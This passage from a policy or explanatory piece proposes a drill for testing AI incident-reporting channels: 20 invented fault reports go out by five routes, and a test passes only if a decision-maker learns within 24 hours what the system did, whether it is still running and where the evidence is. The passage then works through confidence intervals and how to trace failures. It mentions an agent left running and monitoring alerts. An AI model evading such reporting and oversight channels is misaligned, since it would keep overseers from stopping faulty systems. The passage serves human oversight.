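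Other developers will notice that the state is using OpenAI's own incident count against it. Some may respond by recording fewer incidents or giving the state less detail. This is a reason to lower penalties for developers that report promptly and completely, but not to give up court orders, which protect the public from the next incident.

### A drill with 20 reports

A board or regulator can test its channel without waiting for an incident. Someone outside the developer's management writes 20 reports of invented faults and sends four by each of five routes:

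- an employee uses the internal hotline
- a monitoring program raises an alert
- an outside evaluator writes to the board's named contact
- another company's security team writes to the developer
- a member of the public uses the regulator's portal

Some test reports should arrive at night or at a weekend, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. Some should appear to threaten an upcoming release, since people may pass on harmless news more readily. Each report states what the system did, whether it is still doing it, and where the evidence is. A test is passed if the person with power to stop the system can state all three facts within 24 hours. This checks for softened summaries as well as lost messages. The organiser keeps a sealed list of the tests and reveals that a report was a test as soon as the decision-maker responds, so that nobody shuts down a real service.

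Suppose 18 of the 20 reports succeed. A success rate of 90 percent sounds good, but with so few tests, the true rate could be much lower. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 percent. At the lower end, a channel that lost almost one report in three would still have a 2.5 percent chance of delivering at least 18 out of 20. More tests narrow the range:

| Successful reports | 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate |
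|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68 to 99 percent |
| 20 of 20 | 83 to 100 percent |
| 90 of 100 | 82 to 95 percent |
| 180 of 200 | 85 to 94 percent |

The calculation assumes that the test reports succeed or fail independently and that staff treat them like real reports. If staff recognise the tests, the true rate for real reports could be below the whole range. Sending the tests in smaller batches over a year would make them harder to recognise and would show whether the channel gets worse when staff change.

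The two failures are more useful than the overall score. If both came through the hotline, that might be chance, because two random failures among 20 reports would share a route about 16 percent of the time (3 in 19). But the organiser can trace each report to where it stopped. The remedy depends on whether, for example, an inbox was full or a manager rewrote "the agent is still running" as "the team is monitoring the situation". After fixing the cause, the organiser should send several more reports by the same route, including one at the weekend.
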